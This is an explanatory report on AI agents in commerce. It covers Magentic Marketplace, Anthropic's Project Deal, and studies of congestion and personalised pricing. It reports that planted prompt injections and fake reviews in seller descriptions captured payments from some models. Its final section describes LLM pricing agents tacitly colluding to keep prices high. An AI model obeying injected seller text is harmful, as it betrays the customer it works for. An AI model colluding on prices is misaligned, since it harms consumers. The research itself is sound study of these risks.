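Human shoppers differ in taste, which spreads sales across many products. An agent given the same vague request repeatedly tends to choose the same product. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. Some staplers, including Amazon's own brand, never sold. Customers who state their preferences would spread demand more widely, but a product that an agent never picks by default depends entirely on such customers for sales.

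A model update can also shift this demand suddenly. While Allouah and colleagues were working on ACES, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. With the same products on sale, the Fitbit Versa's share of the watches the agent bought fell by 25.1 percentage points, and a Kenmore model's share of the washing machines fell by 25.6. The agent also went from slightly favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row.

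A model may change even if its name doesn't. Between August and September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed. *ChatGPT Gets Pickier* (Robinson, 2026) reports a broader change after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini, which recommended 37% fewer brands than its predecessor. Robinson works for Evertune, which measures brands' visibility in AI answers and so benefits if companies worry about that visibility.

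A seller can rerun its own tests after each model release and avoid ordering stock based on one agent's preferences. Tuning titles to one model is unreliable, as the mousepad's uneven results show. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards that list how much weight each model gives to price, ratings, labels and position. These would help customers choose an agent and help sellers prepare for an update, but they would also show sellers which biases to exploit.

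## Magentic Marketplace and Project Deal: agents buying from agents

The agents in the ACES experiments chose from eight fixed listings. If the seller has an agent too, the buyer's agent can ask about things the listing leaves out and bargain over the price. In late 2025, Microsoft tested this in a simulated market, and Anthropic tested it by letting agents trade its employees' belongings.

### Ordering dinner in a simulated market

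In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave every customer and every business an agent. Each market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. The invented businesses were Mexican restaurants in some markets and contractors in others.

A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches and gets a list of names and descriptions, then messages some of the restaurants to ask about prices and music. A restaurant's agent can reply with a text message or send a proposal that lists dishes and prices, and the customer's agent pays by accepting a proposal. Agents get the list of available actions from the market's software, much as they do with MCP, so the researchers can add refunds or reviews later without breaking existing agents.

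The customer's gain from a purchase is:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *V* is what the meal is worth to her, *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price of the dishes. If flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. A suitable restaurant that charges $10 leaves her $12 better off, while a $9 restaurant with no live music leaves her $9 worse off. This is harsh, since most people would still get some value from a good dinner without live music. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

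### Good search, poor comparison

To see what the conversations added, Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules that used only some of the information. With a keyword search that returned ten businesses per page, the commercial models did better than a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, but no better than one that picked at random among restaurants meeting every requirement. When the search instead returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The agents could therefore handle the questions and the payment, but finding the right businesses was harder.

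When the list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but its customers didn't benefit.

One likely reason is that agents rarely waited for a second offer. They accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more from replying quickly than from improving their food or prices. This may overstate the harm, because if the proposals were identical, like the three businesses in their related test of search order, customers would have lost nothing by taking the first one. But the losses with longer lists suggest that agents also settle early when the offers differ.

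The researchers also let businesses cheat in their descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injections.

| Model | Searching and choosing | Resistance to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Always took the first offer in some tests | Almost complete |
| GPT-4.1 | Near the best possible with ideal search; took the first offer 60% of the time in its best test | Strong |
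| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Near the best possible with ideal search | Strong, except against the most aggressive injection |
| GPT-4o | Always took the first offer in some tests | Weak; injections often captured every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Good with ideal search, much worse with ordinary search | Weak, including against fake awards and reviews |
| Qwen3-4B | The same, and it favoured the third business listed | Weak, including against fake awards and reviews |

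All of these models are at least a year old. Newer ones resist injections much better, as the tests of Opus 5 showed, but they may still accept the first offer without waiting for a second.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the company's San Francisco employees let Claude agents buy and sell possessions for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then exchanged the goods, and one received a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

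Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, but only one run counted. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and nobody knew which they had. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one reported if the choice of model had no effect.

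| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average item sold for about $20, so the stronger model was worth 12% to 13% of the price, whether it was buying or selling. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The experiment assigned models at random but not deals, so some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding keener buyers rather than bargaining better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells both models and charges more for the stronger one. Still, the price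 estimates come from comparing the same items across runs, which makes them fairly convincing for such a small market.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

### Did people notice?

Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 out of 7 when Opus had represented them and 4.06 when Haiku had, where 4 meant fair to both sides. They also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference.

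Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The survey is consistent with that, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. They were also judging both goods and prices, and someone might reasonably prefer a book she wanted to an extra $3. The disadvantage would be even harder to notice outside an experiment, because the owner of the bike would see only the $38, without a second run to show that another agent could have got $65.

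A follow-up suggests that agents also lose value by not knowing enough about the people they represent. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their tastes. Each person and their agent then ranked the same ten books. The agent put a pair of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation and attributes most of the market's shortfall to missing information, not to how the agents traded. As in Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

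### What each kind of market can show

Bansal and colleagues decided what every customer in their simulation wanted and what every restaurant served, so they could calculate the best possible welfare. They could also repeat each experiment and plant fraudulent restaurants without hurting anyone. But their results depend on the rules they wrote, such as one that made a meal without live music worthless, and their simulated customers never changed their minds.

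Project Deal had real goods and real tastes, so results on satisfaction have to come from it rather than from the simulation. It could also reveal problems that nobody had thought to simulate, like the second snowboard. It couldn't measure total welfare, because nobody knew what the bike was worth to its buyer, and the extra $27 was a gain for one colleague and a loss for another. Results on fraud have to come from the simulation, because Project Deal's participants were volunteers who worked together, had been given money to spend and had little reason to cheat.

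### What economists expect

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, start from the costs of using a market: finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help determine how the economy is organised, including what companies make themselves and what they buy. Agents could do much of this work very cheaply. They can also bargain for longer than people, who want to get negotiations over with. An agent could start haggling over a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and run many such negotiations at once.

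In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the effort of explaining one's situation to a new provider. Someone may stay with a mediocre tax preparer because she would have to explain her whole financial history to a new one. If her agent could explain it to ten preparers for her, switching would be easy.

The two experiments support only some of these papers' predictions.

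| Prediction | Evidence from Magentic Marketplace | Evidence from Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper search leads to better purchases | Mixed: agents did well with good search results, but longer lists hurt | None, since nobody traded without an agent for comparison |
| Agents bargain at length with many parties | Mostly against: agents contacted few businesses and took early offers | Some: agents made counter-offers, and rival bids raised the price of a ruby |
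| Nearly free enquiries cause congestion | None, since the welfare measure ignores the cost of replying | None |
| Sellers tailor prices to what agents reveal | None | One suggestive case, described below |
| Better agents get better terms | Indirect: customers' welfare varied by model | Yes, about $2.50 per item |
| Open networks spread the benefits more widely than closed ones | None, since every agent could contact any other | None, since Anthropic supplied every agent |

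### A hundred enquiries for one job

Congestion occurs when an action takes little effort but responding to it takes a lot. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. If applicants can use AI to write tailored cover letters with almost no effort, it makes sense for each of them to apply everywhere, and employers then struggle to find the right candidate. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question whether congestion could wipe out the gains from easier search.

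Suppose a customer needs a small repair, and sellers' quotes are spread evenly between $80 and $120. If her agent gets *n* quotes, the lowest will on average be:

80 + 40 / (*n* + 1)

The expected price is $90.00 with 3 quotes and $80.40 with 100. The *n*th quote lowers it by 40 / (*n*(*n* + 1)), so the hundredth saves the customer less than half a cent. Suppose a reply costs a seller 5 cents if an agent writes it, or $2.50 if a person spends five minutes on it. If the customer paid a fee to each seller who replied, her agent would keep asking for quotes until the next one was worth less than the fee.

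| Cost of an enquiry to the customer | Sellers contacted | Expected lowest quote | Cost of replies if agents write them | Cost of replies if people write them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own time, as today | 3 | $90.00 | $0.15 | $7.50 |
| Nothing | 100 | $80.40 | $5.00 | $250.00 |
| A 1-cent fee | 62 | $80.63 | $3.10 | $155.00 |
| A 5-cent fee | 27 | $81.43 | $1.35 | $67.50 |

If enquiries are free and people write the replies, sellers would together spend $250 competing for an $80 job, so they would soon stop answering. Charging the customer $2.50 per enquiry, the cost of a reply, would bring the number of enquiries back to three.

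Congestion is a much smaller problem if agents write the replies. Going from 3 enquiries to 100 saves the customer $9.60 and costs sellers $4.85. A 5-cent fee improves on this because it cuts the cost of replies by $3.65 and raises the expected quote by only $1.03. But the customer also pays $1.35 in fees, so she gains only if competition makes sellers pass on their savings.

All of this assumes her agent compares the quotes. If it contacts 100 sellers and takes the first offer, as many agents did in Microsoft's market, she pays $100 on average, more than if she had asked three sellers herself.

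Shahidi and colleagues point to Cloudflare, which already lets websites charge AI crawlers for each page, so the crawler pays for the load it creates. Metered access to business software could have a similar effect. Platforms can also limit the number of enquiries directly. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites earlier research on matching platforms in which limiting or redirecting applications restored the welfare lost to congestion. Either method would probably disadvantage new sellers, because an agent that has to ration its enquiries will tend to use them on businesses it already knows.

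### When more information raises prices

An agent that explains what its principal wants also helps the seller work out what the principal would pay. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to lead to more personalised prices, which could bring in customers for whom a uniform price is too high but could also let sellers charge more to people with few alternatives. An agent could protect its principal by withholding some of this information. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent began by saying it had up to $100 for the right bike, which few human hagglers would do. The seller's agent doesn't seem to have exploited this, since it asked for $75 and accepted $65, but a shop's pricing software might.

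Prices can rise even without personalisation. In the model in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026), easier search generally helps consumers if it reveals the same information as before. Search that reveals more about each seller can leave them worse off by weakening competition. For example, two caterers who look interchangeable have to compete on price. If an agent finds out that only one can handle a guest's allergy, that caterer can charge more, although the customer avoids booking the wrong one.

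People without agents may lose in a different way. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) cites a simulation in which, as booking bots spread, airlines could collect fees added during booking only from people who still booked for themselves. Businesses would then have a reason to make those fees worse. Paying for a better agent may not help everyone either. In Project Deal, each side gained by having Opus, but when both had it, much of the advantage cancelled out and both would have had to pay for the larger model.

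### Open networks and walled gardens

Rothschild and colleagues describe two ways the market could develop. In a "web of agents", any customer's agent can deal with any business's agent, much as any browser can open any website. In a walled garden, the company that supplies the assistant decides which businesses it may contact, as an app store decides which apps to admit. That company can keep out frauds and compensate customers for an agent's mistakes. It can also charge businesses heavily for access, and some form of paid ranking would probably replace advertising. An open web would put more downward pressure on these charges, but someone else would have to provide the identity checks and ratings.

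These researchers work for Microsoft, and they list its Copilot among the assistants well placed to become a walled garden. In a Microsoft article, Rothschild accepts that tightly constrained markets offer more safety and control, but says it is "worth it to fight for the more open future".

Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, look at the same choice from the customer's side. A "bring-your-own" agent can compare shops and carry the customer's preferences between them, but a platform may slow it down or block it. A "bowling-shoe" agent, which the customer borrows from the platform, works smoothly there but may steer her towards whatever the platform wants to sell. Muse is a bring-your-own agent, and Walmart's Sparky is a bowling-shoe agent. So far, most large retailers have limited outside agents, which suggests that a fully open web won't come about just because the protocols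 allow it.

### Pricing agents that don't undercut each other

Sellers can also use agents to set prices. Competitors may keep prices high without an agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. Neither Microsoft's market nor Anthropic's could show this, because sellers didn't watch each other's prices and adjust their own over a long period.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested it with four sellers of similar products that cost $1 to make. If each seller considers only its immediate profit, the price settles at about $1.33. The four would earn most together at $2.05, but a seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period, and the others' profits fall to 0.08. The agents couldn't communicate and were prompted to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of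 coordination.

Lee measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured over 200 periods. Four agents running Anthropic's cheapest model captured 79% of it, more than doubling their competitive profit. The figure was 72% for Google's cheapest model and 24% for DeepSeek's. Agents running OpenAI's captured none because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove customers away.

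In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents often fail to sustain high prices when sellers differ. Two agents told to value long-term profit priced 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent valued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its competitor's prices. Adding sellers first raised prices, to 36% above the competitive level with three, then lowered them to 11% with four and 3% with five. The four-seller result seems hard to reconcile with Lee's, but Keppo and colleagues used a different model, DeepSeek-R1, and Lee's experiments show how much the model matters.

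Mixing models also protects against collusion less than these results suggest. In Lee's mixed markets, collusion didn't fall significantly on average, and adding Google's model increased it. Only the market with one agent from each company was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market.

How a business sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where competition normally pushes prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw recent prices, including their competitor's, and set a new price each period could keep prices high. Agents that periodically used a summary of their own profits to choose a price range moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who read only the prompts could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

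These are laboratory markets, and evidence from real ones mostly concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose where both local competitors had adopted such software, but not where only one had. Competition law would struggle with cases like this because it generally requires an agreement. It could also be hard to decide whom to blame, because the most profitable seller may not be the one leading prices up. In Lee's mixed markets, Google's model set the highest prices and held them, while the Anthropic and DeepSeek models priced a few cents lower and took more of the profit.
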